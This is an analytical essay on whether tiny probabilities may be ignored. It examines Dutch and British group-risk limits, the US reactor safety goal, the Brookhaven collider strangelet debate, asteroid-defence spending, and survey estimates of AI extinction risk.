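For chemical plants, Dutch officials used a line with a slope of −2:

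F ≤ 0.001 ÷ N²

Staatscourant (2002), the Dutch government gazette, defined group risk by the yearly probabilities that an accident at a facility directly kills at least 10, 100 or 1,000 people nearby. The formula allows a probability of 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 and 1 in a billion for 1,000. The table compares this limit with one that starts at the same probability for 10 deaths but falls only tenfold each time the number of deaths rises tenfold, and with a discounter who ignores any yearly probability below 1 in a million.

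| Deaths (N or more) | Dutch criterion | Dutch F × N | Proportional limit | Proportional F × N | Discounter's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 | 1 in 1 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | 1 in 1 million |

If every accident kills exactly N people, F × N is the expected number of deaths per year. The proportional limit caps this number at one death per 10,000 years, whether each accident kills 10 people or 1,000. The stricter Dutch criterion allows only a hundredth as many expected deaths from accidents that kill 1,000 as from accidents that kill 10.

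The discounter would ignore an accident with a yearly probability of 1 in 2 million, however many people it would kill. Under the Dutch criterion, that probability is a twentieth of the limit if the accident would kill ten people, and 500 times the limit if it would kill a thousand. This is hard to reconcile with the third step of the argument from regulators' cutoffs, which says that such small probabilities carry no weight in a rational decision. If they carried none, officials would have no reason to prefer a probability of 1 in a billion to one of 1 in 2 million.

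A discounter could reply that the small risks of individual flights add up to almost certain crashes. That reply is weaker for reactors and chemical plants, where even the total risk can be tiny. If 1,000 plants each had exactly the accident frequency that the Dutch criterion allows for 1,000 deaths, the chance of any such accident in fifty years would be about 1 in 20,000. Buffon would ignore a chance that small, so he could not explain why officials should mind if it rose to 1 in 15,000.

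Monton could explain the Dutch criterion, because 1 in a billion is still two million times his threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion. The Dutch line would fall to that threshold only for accidents that kill about 1.4 million people, and the official figures stop at 1,000 deaths. The criterion is therefore evidence against high thresholds for discounting, but it is little evidence for or against very low ones.

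### Britain's two regulators

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates industrial safety, proposed a much looser limit in 2001. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats the risk of an industrial accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based the figure on Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived around a group of industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements to the sites, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

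HSE later extended this single point into a line with a slope of −1. The extension appears in HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a guide for assessing major chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn. Because 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, the line is

F ≤ 0.01 ÷ N

The British line allows a frequency of 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 deaths, 10,000 times the Dutch figure. The imaginary plant with the three accidents is below the British line for every number of deaths. By the Dutch criterion, its frequency is 11 times too high for 10 deaths and 1,000 times too high for 1,000 deaths.

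A plant below the British line may still have to become safer. The guidance assumes a second line a hundred times lower. Operators whose risk falls between the two lines should make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means taking every available precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guidance puts the value of preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices, and mentions a suggestion that operators facing the highest tolerable risks should spend up to ten times the value of a precaution's benefit on it.

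Suppose a new valve would reduce the yearly chance of a 50-death accident by 1 in 100,000 for thirty years. On average it would save 50 × 0.00001 × 30 = 0.015 lives, worth about £25,000. With the tenfold weighting, it would be worth buying for up to about £250,000. An official who calculates this way multiplies a small probability by a large harm, as expected utility theory requires, and then weights the result in favor of safety.

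Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), is stricter than HSE. In its safety principles, ONR (2014) sets two levels for the total yearly risk that accidents at a site cause 100 or more deaths, including later deaths from cancer. A risk above 1 in 100,000 is unacceptable, whereas HSE's line would allow 1 in 10,000 for the same number of deaths. A risk below 1 in 10 million is broadly acceptable. ONR's upper level matches the 1990 Barnes report on the proposed Hinkley Point C reactor, which held that an accident causing one hundred to several hundred deaths should not happen more than once in 100,000 years.

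ONR also limits how often accidents may happen according to the radiation dose that a person outside the site would receive, on the premise that accidents with larger consequences should be rarer. The frequency it deems unacceptable falls tenfold with each tenfold increase in dose, from once a year for doses of 0.1 to 1 millisievert to once in 10,000 years for doses above 1,000 millisieverts. Here, ONR follows the proportional pattern.

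Both British agencies regard a yearly risk of death to one person as broadly acceptable below one in a million. This is the same number that discounters might hope to borrow from cancer regulators. But for an accident that kills at least a hundred people, ONR's broadly acceptable level is ten times lower. An agency that uses one in a million for a single death does not, then, use it for every loss. (Limits of this kind have also attracted interest outside heavy industry: Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, draw on them to discuss how much risk AI companies should accept.)

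HSE even contradicts probability discounting. It believes society finds some risks unacceptable because the consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood of the risk being realised." HSE gives no example there, and the statement would rule out a great deal if officials applied it literally. Still, it would be strange to cite HSE as an authority for ignoring improbable catastrophes.

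### The American goal for reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a safety goal that takes no account of how many people die at once. Under this goal, which Adler quotes from a 1986 commission statement, an average individual near a nuclear plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident that is no more than a thousandth of the risk from the other accidents Americans generally face. That limit is about 1 in 2 million a year, which implies that other accidents kill about 1 person in 2,000 each year.

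Suppose two reactors, one with a thousand neighbors and the other with a million, each have a 1 in 3 million yearly chance of an accident that kills all their neighbors. Both meet the goal, because each neighbor's risk is below 1 in 2 million. Yet the expected number of deaths is about one every 3,000 years at the first reactor and one every three years at the second. Even the first reactor's risk is more than 300 times what the Dutch criterion allows for a thousand deaths.

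Stricter limits for catastrophes are therefore common but not universal. The American goal gives little support to the view that tiny probabilities may be ignored, because it measures the reactor's risk against the risks people already face. If ordinary life became ten times safer, the same goal would require the reactor to become ten times safer too. But a probability that was too small to matter would still be too small if there were fewer car crashes.

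The goal may instead rest on fairness. As with the cancer limits, fairness is a reason to cap each neighbor's risk, no matter how many neighbors there are.

### Is one large accident worse than many small ones?

Even people who think every probability counts disagree about how steep the Dutch line should be. At a slope of −2, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times rarer, as though it were a hundred times as bad. A thousand deaths at once would then be 10,000 times as bad as ten. If ten deaths count as a loss of $100 million, or $10 million each, a thousand deaths count as $1 trillion, or $1 billion each.

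A regulator who reasons this way may save fewer lives. Suppose the regulator can fund only one of two safety projects. The first would remove a 1 in 1 million yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, saving 0.001 lives a year on average. The second would remove a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 people, saving 0.01. If the badness of an accident grows with the square of the number of deaths, the first project is ten times as valuable, although the second would save ten times as many lives on average. People at risk from smaller accidents could reasonably object that their deaths count for less.

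HSE came to share some of these doubts. Its guidance for chemical sites says that recent research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight in an explicit formula, so HSE preferred to use expected deaths when judging whether an operator had done enough. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that such judgments should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go." An official could follow that guidance either by counting every death equally or by giving extra weight to deaths that happen together.

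The best argument for giving large accidents extra weight is that they do harm that a count of deaths leaves out. HSE mentions public outcry, political reaction and loss of confidence in the regulator. ONR describes its 100-death target as a surrogate for wider harms such as environmental damage and the cost of cleaning up. A gas cloud that kills 2,000 people might also force a town to evacuate for months, while a hundred separate fires that kill 20 people each might not. If these other losses grow faster than the number of deaths, someone who maximizes expected utility should also want a line with a slope steeper than −1.

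But the other losses would have to be very large to justify the Dutch slope. Suppose an accident that kills ten people does no other harm, and each death counts as $10 million. The deaths in an accident that kills a thousand would then count as $10 billion, and the outcry, evacuation and cleanup would have to add $990 billion. A nuclear accident might conceivably cost that much, but a chemical explosion is unlikely to.

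This dispute does not help the discounter much. A fixed threshold would permit the same frequency however many people an accident killed, whereas both sides want the permitted frequency to fall as the number of deaths rises. Critics of extra aversion want it to fall in proportion to the deaths, and defenders want it to fall faster.

### Limits that do not bind

A discounter might object that regulators don't take these limits seriously enough for them to count as evidence. The Dutch government's limit for group risk was a nonbinding "orientation value." Local or provincial authorities could approve a plant that exceeded it, but they had to justify the group risk they were accepting.

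They also disagreed about how to measure it. *Groepsrisico chemie sterk afgenomen*, a report by the Dutch environment ministry (Ministerie van VROM), lists differences of interpretation, including which people to count, whether to assume the permitted or the average quantity of chemicals, and how to treat a company that has split up. Splitting can matter a great deal, because if each of ten companies on one site is allowed a 1 in a billion chance of killing a thousand people, the site as a whole could have a 1 in 100 million chance. HSE tries to prevent this by assessing all the chemical units that one company controls at one location together. But it also counts a whole railway line that carries dangerous goods as a single activity, so a long line and a small factory may face the same limit.

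The British limits are flexible too. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines to be interpreted with common sense. According to its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, its policy was not to enforce reductions in risks that were "purely societally based," meaning that the risk to each person was low enough but too many people could die together. Operators were expected to take cheap or reasonably priced precautions voluntarily. ONR's framework has no legal status of its own, although operators have a legal duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable.

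All this makes the group-risk limits weaker evidence of what regulators will insist on. But agencies also treat the one-in-a-million cancer limit as a starting point in many cases, and they often accept higher risks. So a discounter cannot consistently use the cancer limit as evidence of what rational people ignore while dismissing the group-risk limits because officials sometimes allow risks above them.

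The Dutch rules also included a cutoff that saved officials effort. According to *Risicoberekeningen hogedrukaardgasleidingen ontwikkeling Grolseweg 19 te Beltrum*, a risk study for a development near gas pipelines, authorities needed to give only a limited justification if the group risk was at most a tenth of the orientation value. This is a de minimis cutoff on Adler's broad definition. But the orientation value falls as the number of deaths rises, so the probability below which officials may do less work falls too.

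### Accidents too rare for the main analysis

Nuclear regulators do leave the rarest faults out of some calculations. ONR expects operators to carry out a design-basis analysis, a demanding study of whether the plant can withstand particular faults. ONR does not expect this analysis for faults that would start less often than once in 100,000 years, however much radiation they could release.

ONR uses other methods for the faults that this rule excludes, so the rule resembles probability discounting only when taken alone. A probabilistic analysis adds up the frequencies of many possible sequences of events, and a severe accident analysis considers accidents that are "major but very unlikely." ONR also wants operators to prepare for accidents beyond the design basis by storing equipment where it would survive, writing procedures and testing them in exercises. These preparations would be pointless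 if the accidents had a probability of zero. Like the cutoffs for levees and unlikely models, this cutoff saves effort on one kind of study, and the more severe possibilities are still studied separately.

The draft revision of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, published for consultation in July 2026, says operators should demonstrate that they have "practically eliminated" accidents with large or early releases of radiation. They can do so by showing either that such an accident is physically impossible or, with a high degree of confidence, that safety measures make it extremely unlikely. "Practically eliminated" is a newer phrase and sounds even more like discounting. But operators have to make the accident improbable and supply the evidence, particularly for the worst releases, whereas a discounter can ignore an improbable accident without doing anything about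 it.

The lower of ONR's two levels for accidents that kill 100 or more people better supports the view that tiny probabilities may be ignored. The draft keeps the figure of 1 in 10 million but calls it a "regulatory focus level." It says inspectors should not seek further improvements if a credible estimate of the risk is below that level. The level is the same whether an accident would kill a hundred people or a hundred thousand, so above a hundred deaths it behaves like a fixed threshold.

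ONR's stated reason is that looking further would not be a reasonable use of its resources. That reason holds for an accident that would kill a hundred people. At $10 million per death, a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of such an accident is an expected loss of $100 a year, which would not pay for an hour or two of an inspector's time. For a hundred thousand deaths, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, or $6 million over sixty years, and further inspection could well be worthwhile. If inspectors apply the level to both cases, the saving in effort justifies it only for the smaller accident. In both cases, the operator still has a legal duty to take reasonable precautions below the level.

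The framework may soon change. In March 2026, the UK government promised Parliament that an independent expert panel would review how the nuclear sector interprets the limits of tolerable risk. ONR (2026) says it will update its framework once it has the panel's findings.

ONR also disregards small risks when it says that analysts should not predict cancer deaths by adding up trivial radiation doses across a large population. Nobody knows whether such small doses harm anyone. That distinguishes this policy from the otherwise similar mistake in Celebratory Gunfire, where each person ignores the small but known danger from a bullet and nobody counts the likely victim. The physicist Weinberg argues in *Science and Its Limits* that if a dose is small compared with natural background radiation, any harmful effect it has can never be determined. This is a reason to distrust the predicted number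 of deaths, whether that number is small or large.

Weinberg also considers extending the de minimis cutoff to accidents. An accident with severe enough consequences and an estimated probability below about 1 in a billion a year could count as an act of God, like an earthquake. The law would then make Congress responsible for compensation above a fixed amount. His suggestion is about who should pay the victims, and there would be no point in deciding that in advance if one treated the accident's probability as zero.

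## The Brookhaven collider: judging a tiny chance of human extinction

The official Dutch limits for chemical accidents stop at 1,000 deaths, but in 1999 officials at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York had to consider whether a machine they were about to start might kill everyone. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light, and some people feared that the collisions could create a kind of matter that would consume the Earth. This case is closer to Pascal's mugging than a cancer limit is, because the disaster could happen only once and would almost certainly never happen.

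### How the scare began

According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the scare began in the July 1999 issue of *Scientific American*, when the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm fears that RHIC would create a black hole. He added that the collider might produce lumps of matter called strangelets, although he thought a disaster "not plausible." The *Sunday Times* soon ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth." As *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) recounts, the laboratory's director, John Marburger, appointed a committee of four, including Wilczek, to investigate.

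Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Some theorists think that "strange matter," which also contains strange quarks, might be more stable. A strangelet is a small lump of strange matter. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would behave like an ordinary nucleus. A negatively charged one would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, then attract another. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, describe how this might continue until the Earth became a ball about 100 meters in radius.

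The committee (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues) published its findings in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. A catastrophe would require strange matter to be stable in bulk and small lumps of it to last long enough to do damage. RHIC would also have to be able to make such lumps, and they would have to be negatively charged. The committee thought each condition unlikely and concluded that established physics "firmly excluded" a disaster.

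### Evidence from the Moon and the stars

They also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Similar collisions happen naturally when cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, hit the Moon. Over the Moon's lifetime, iron nuclei have struck iron on its surface about 10^28 times at energies like those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. The Moon has not turned into strange matter, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare or impossible.

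Dar and colleagues noticed a gap in this argument. A strangelet created on the Moon might move so fast that it would break apart when it hit other nuclei. At RHIC, two beams would meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. They therefore considered head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Strangelets from those collisions would drift into star-forming clouds and later cause the stars to explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per thousand years in a typical galaxy, which limits how often collisions can produce such strangelets.

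The table shows the resulting limits for RHIC's planned ten years of operation. The last column is each probability multiplied by the six billion people alive at the time.

| Evidence and assumption | Probability of catastrophe is at most | Expected deaths are at most |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, counting iron collisions at lower energies | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Exploding stars, if the Earth's destruction would be fast | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
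| Exploding stars, if it would be slow | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, counting only nuclei as heavy as gold, at lower energies | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, counting iron collisions only at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, counting only nuclei as heavy as gold, at RHIC's energy | No useful limit | No useful limit |

These are upper limits, so the true probability could be far lower. If physicists' current theories are correct, it was zero. But the limits depend on assumptions about strangelets. For example, the star limits fail if a strangelet would last long enough to destroy the Earth but decay before it could drift into a new star.

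Both groups initially overstated what their limits showed. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years." If the probability were at their main limit, RHIC would make an average of one killer strangelet in that time, and the chance of destroying the Earth would be about 63 percent. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of roughly 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error."

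### Kent's objection

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected to these reassurances, and the Brookhaven reviewers removed theirs. In their revised version, they rely mainly on the theoretical arguments and do not try to decide what probability would be acceptable. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, leaves those arguments aside and asks whether the limits would have been reassuring enough by themselves.

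He thinks they would not. If all we know is that a probability is no higher than some limit, he argues, we should ask whether we would go ahead if it were exactly at the limit. For the main limit of Dar and colleagues, the expected number of deaths would then be

1/50,000,000 × 6,000,000,000 = 120

Kent imagines that RHIC was certain to kill exactly 120 people. He is confident that politicians would never have approved it, and guesses that most people would accept at most about ten deaths. He then adds a principle of risk aversion, under which a gamble with human lives is at least as bad as certainly losing the expected number of lives. It follows that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people.

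A probability discounter with a threshold of one in a million would reject that principle. Kent mentions that De Rújula, one of the physicists who derived the limit, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent correctly replies that standard risk analysis supports the multiplication, but that would not persuade such a discounter.

Kent starts from British policy on nuclear waste to find an acceptable level of risk. The National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed people until it was below one in a million a year. Kent assumes that an accident of this kind would kill about five people, which gives 0.000005 expected deaths a year. For a disaster that would kill six billion people to have an expected toll that low, its yearly probability can be at most about 1 in a quadrillion (10^−15). Kent thinks an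 acceptable risk would have to be far lower.

This counts only people already alive. If Earth could support ten billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived for a hundred years, extinction would prevent about 10^17 future lives. That is ten million times the number of deaths Kent counted before, so he divides his limit by ten million and gets 10^−22. He admits that this step is controversial.

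Kent therefore starts from the same number as the argument from regulators' cutoffs, one in a million. But he holds the expected number of deaths fixed, as the British limit for industrial accidents does, rather than the probability.

But his figures are stricter than expected utility theory requires. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, a yearly extinction risk of 1 in a quadrillion is an expected loss of $60, counting only people now alive. A society that banned every experiment with a larger expected loss would give up much useful research. The radiation board's number was the risk at which operators could stop looking for improvements, and a larger risk may be worth taking if the benefit is large enough.

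Kent accepts part of this criticism. He agrees that the benefits of RHIC might justify some risk, but says nobody had made that case, and that benefits cannot make a risk negligible. He also thinks physicists could have lowered the limits considerably by doing more theoretical work and starting with smaller experiments.

### The asteroid test

Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, considered a less demanding standard, which Kent calls the "asteroid test." An asteroid ten kilometers wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years and might well wipe out humanity. Allowing for some doubt about whether it would, Kent puts the natural risk of extinction from asteroids at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion a year. Under the asteroid test, an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion a year.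 A stricter version requires it to be much smaller than that.

The main limit from exploding stars is 1 in 50 million over ten years, or 1 in 500 million a year, which is too high by a factor of two. The limit from the Moon, 1 in 100,000, is too high by a factor of a thousand.

Kent reports that many thoughtful people find the test reasonable, but he sides with those who find it irrational. He asks why a natural danger should entitle anyone to add an avoidable one. Nearly everyone alive today will die of natural causes within 120 years, yet an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse those deaths by pointing out that they add little to the natural death rate. Asteroid impacts are also partly avoidable, since people can look for asteroids and may be able to deflect them.

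In *Fallacies of risk*, Hansson (2004) calls this kind of mistake the "sheer size fallacy." It is the argument that people should accept a risk because they already accept a bigger one. One of his examples, which Curry (2013) reprints, is the claim that you must accept a technology because it is less dangerous than a falling meteorite. Hansson answers that nobody has to choose between the two. The same is true of RHIC, since running or canceling it would not have changed the chance of an asteroid impact.

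The argument for natural benchmarks is stronger for radiation. Weinberg argues that natural radiation cannot have been very harmful, because humanity has survived it everywhere, so a small addition should be acceptable. But survival is much weaker evidence about a rare event that would kill everyone, since nobody would be alive to notice if it had happened. A natural level of risk is also only what people have had to live with, and it may be far too high. If astronomers discovered that asteroid impacts were a thousand times more common than they had thought, the test would permit a collider a thousand times more dangerous. This problem remains even if we can clearly separate natural from artificial risks.

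The test gives little support to probability discounting in any case, because it compares one extinction risk with another and so holds the stakes fixed, as a cancer limit does. It also doesn't treat an accepted risk as zero. At the test's limit, the expected number of deaths in today's population is about eight a year.

### What the asteroid budget shows

If governments spend money on the risk of extinction from asteroids, they are apparently unwilling to ignore a probability of about 1 in a billion a year. In its *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025), NASA requested $304.2 million for planetary defense, including $266.3 million for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for asteroids near the Earth. According to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*, Congress raised the telescope's funding to $300 million. The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact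 may still impact planetary defense* (2025) gives fall 2027 as the earliest launch date.

But the telescope will also look for smaller asteroids, which hit the Earth far more often. Gardner's *Risk* reports the astronomer Clark Chapman's estimate that humanity has a one-in-a-million chance of being surprised by a "doomsday rock" in the next century. An asteroid 300 meters wide, which could devastate a small country, has a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting the Earth in any given year, or 1 in 5,000 over ten years. That is above even Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so a discounter could pay for the telescope and still give no weight to extinction.

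The two theories assign the telescope different values. If a 300-meter asteroid would kill a million people, the expected number of deaths is 20 a year. Chapman's estimate for the doomsday rock implies an expected 80 deaths a year in a population of eight billion, although such an impact is 2,000 times less likely. Someone who maximizes expected utility would count both dangers, while Buffon would count only the smaller asteroid, so the budget does not show which theory Congress agrees with. Money for a search that could find only ten-kilometer asteroids would be much better evidence.

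### When the calculation may be wrong

So far, the probabilities for RHIC have come from calculations that might contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report gives the probability of a catastrophe, it really gives the probability on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

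P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 in a billion. The argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. Even if it is flawed, we think a catastrophe very unlikely, and put the chance at 1 in 1,000. The two parts of the formula are then

0.000000001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.000000001

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The expected number of deaths among the 6.5 billion people alive in 2008 rises from 6.5 to about 6,500.

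A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. In 1954, American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo bomb to produce an explosion of four to eight megatons. It produced one of 15 megatons because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The argument from exploding stars took around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had about a 3 in 1,000 chance of containing one.

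After RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out a flaw in the case for its safety. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, they noted that people will always find that their own planet has survived, however common such disasters are. The problem is most serious for another feared disaster, in which a collision changes the state of empty space and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything. Nobody could see that happen elsewhere and live, whereas strangelets would usually leave visible evidence on other planets. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation to calculate a new upper limit on the risk from accelerators of 1 in a trillion a year, which they called "reassuringly small."

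Kent argued in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that their correction was also flawed. They had assumed that disasters before the Earth formed would have prevented it from forming, but a strangelet that passed through the region earlier would probably have been long gone. Kent concluded that nothing can be inferred from the Earth's formation date about how common such disasters are.

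These mistakes make a probability cutoff hard to apply. In the example above, a discounter with a threshold of 1 in 10 million would ignore the report's figure of 1 in a billion but would have to count the corrected one. The corrected figure depends on a guess about how likely a catastrophe is if the report's argument is flawed. If that chance were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would be only 2 in a billion, and the discounter could ignore it again. Ord and colleagues admit we have very little idea what this number should be. An expected utility maximizer has to make the same guess, but would give billions of possible deaths some weight whatever the guess was, while the discounter might give them none.

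Better arguments can reduce the problem. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, physicists argued that any black holes it produced would quickly evaporate. If that was wrong, other physics implied that the black holes could not lose their electric charge and remain dangerous. If that was wrong too, such black holes would already have destroyed old stars that we still observe. A catastrophe would require all three arguments to fail.

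Still, *Probing the Improbable* does not show that we must take truly minute probabilities into account. Ord and colleagues argue that the probability of disaster is often higher than a report suggests, but a discounter can accept this and apply the threshold to the corrected probability. If someone has allowed for every possible error and still puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10^20, the paper gives the discounter no new reason to consider it. Ord and colleagues do assume that a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss, but the discounter denies this principle.

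The paper could make very low thresholds less useful, though. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a CERN physicist spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster. That is far below Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, but few people could be sure enough of a complicated physical argument to keep their overall probability below the threshold. Ord and colleagues do not think this forbids everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but with no plausible way for that to happen, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out.

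### The collider ran

RHIC is the discounter's best case, since officials let its experiments begin anyway. Nobody in the debate demanded zero risk. Even Kent would have accepted a probability far enough below 10^−22. Several of the scientists involved thought a limit of 1 in 50 million was reassuring enough by itself, although the possible loss was the whole human race.

An expected utility maximizer may find it hard to justify running RHIC. Suppose the experiments were worth $1 billion. If only people already alive count, the benefit outweighs any extinction risk below about 1 in 60 million. If Kent's 10^17 future lives count equally, the risk has to be below 1 in a quadrillion, and Ord and colleagues' paper might make one doubt that anyone could be so confident. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million can approve the experiments much more easily. Monton's threshold of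 1 in 2 quadrillion hardly helps, since it is even lower than the risk an expected utility maximizer could accept.

But science may benefit future people too. Kent points out that RHIC had some chance, perhaps well above 1 in a quadrillion, of contributing to a discovery that would save or enable many future lives. A maximizer who counts future people has to include both this chance and the chance of extinction, and it is unclear whether the expected benefit or the expected harm would be larger.

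The reviewers did not argue that a tiny chance of disaster could be ignored either. They had no need to, because they relied on physical arguments that a dangerous strangelet could not occur. They had also claimed that the numerical limits on the risk were comfortable, but they withdrew that claim when Kent challenged it.

An older decision looks more like a cutoff. Before the first atomic bomb test, scientists at Los Alamos considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In a 1959 interview, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent found no calculation that could have produced this number. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought the number was far too high and that Compton had made it up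 "off the top of his head".

If Compton did use that limit, he was willing to accept a chance of about 1 in 300,000 that everyone would die. But he was weighing that risk against the chance that Nazi Germany would win the war, so he may have given the risk full weight and judged it worth taking. His example also supports the discounter only if his judgment was sound. The decision to run RHIC likewise supports the discounter only if it was sound, and the approval process does not inspire much confidence. Kent believes that the US government authorized the collider partly because of the review's first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get a new authorization after the reviewers withdrew their claims about risk.

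## AI extinction risk measured against regulators' cutoffs

The physicists who worried about Brookhaven's collider argued over limits such as 1 in 50 million. People who estimate the chance that AI will destroy humanity usually give whole percentages. Even if probabilities below one in a million (0.0001 percent) could be ignored, nearly all of these people would still have to take the danger into account.

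### Surveys and forecasts

The best-known figures for AI extinction risk come from a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, reports in its *FAQ* that 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15 percent. Some of them estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers to this question had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, and that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The other participants answered similar questions about losing control of AI or about the next hundred years, and their medians were 5 or 10 percent.

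*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports newer figures from a panel of AI experts surveyed between May 19 and June 10, 2026. They estimated the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. In a scenario where AI progresses slowly and is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median estimates were 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. In a scenario where AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, they were 1, 5 and 10 percent for the same years.

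*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) collects several lower estimates. The lowest is from Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI will cause extinction or a similar disaster. "Superforecasters" are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and Metaculus is a website where users make forecasts.

| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Estimate | Multiple of one in a million | Reported by |
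|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% (median) | 50,000 | Kauk |
| AI experts, 2026, rapid progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 10% (median) | 100,000 | *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* |
| AI experts, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% (median) | 20,000 | *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI, by 2100 | About 3% (from means) | 30,000 | Growiec and Prettner |
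| Superforecasters | AI doom | 0.38% | 3,800 | Growiec and Prettner |
| Yann LeCun | AI doom | Below 0.01% | Below 100 | Growiec and Prettner |

Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of 1 in 10 is in the same range as the higher figures, but he made it before most of today's AI systems existed.

Some of these numbers cover outcomes other than extinction, such as a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity or a loss of control over our future in which nobody dies. AI Impacts says it is unclear how much of the researchers' 5 percent is for literal extinction, and sees some evidence that the share is low. Even if the share were only a tenth, the chance of extinction would be 0.5 percent, or 5,000 times the cutoff.

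The answers also depend heavily on who gives them. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question as the AI researchers, and its median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 percent. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. Experts can also give higher probabilities when less harm is needed to count as a catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but $100 billion in losses was enough to count as catastrophic.

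Kauk also asked 241 language models the researchers' question. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. He doubts that these are independent judgments, since 18 percent of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. The models may mostly be repeating what people have written.

Many regulators' limits are annual, so the comparison depends on the period used. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, the 2 percent risk in the slow scenario is about 1 in 3,700 per year, which is still 270 times one in a million. Per day, it is about 1 in 1.4 million, just under the cutoff. A discounter who applied the cutoff to each day separately could therefore ignore the risk, but could also ignore a 2 percent chance of any other disaster this century.

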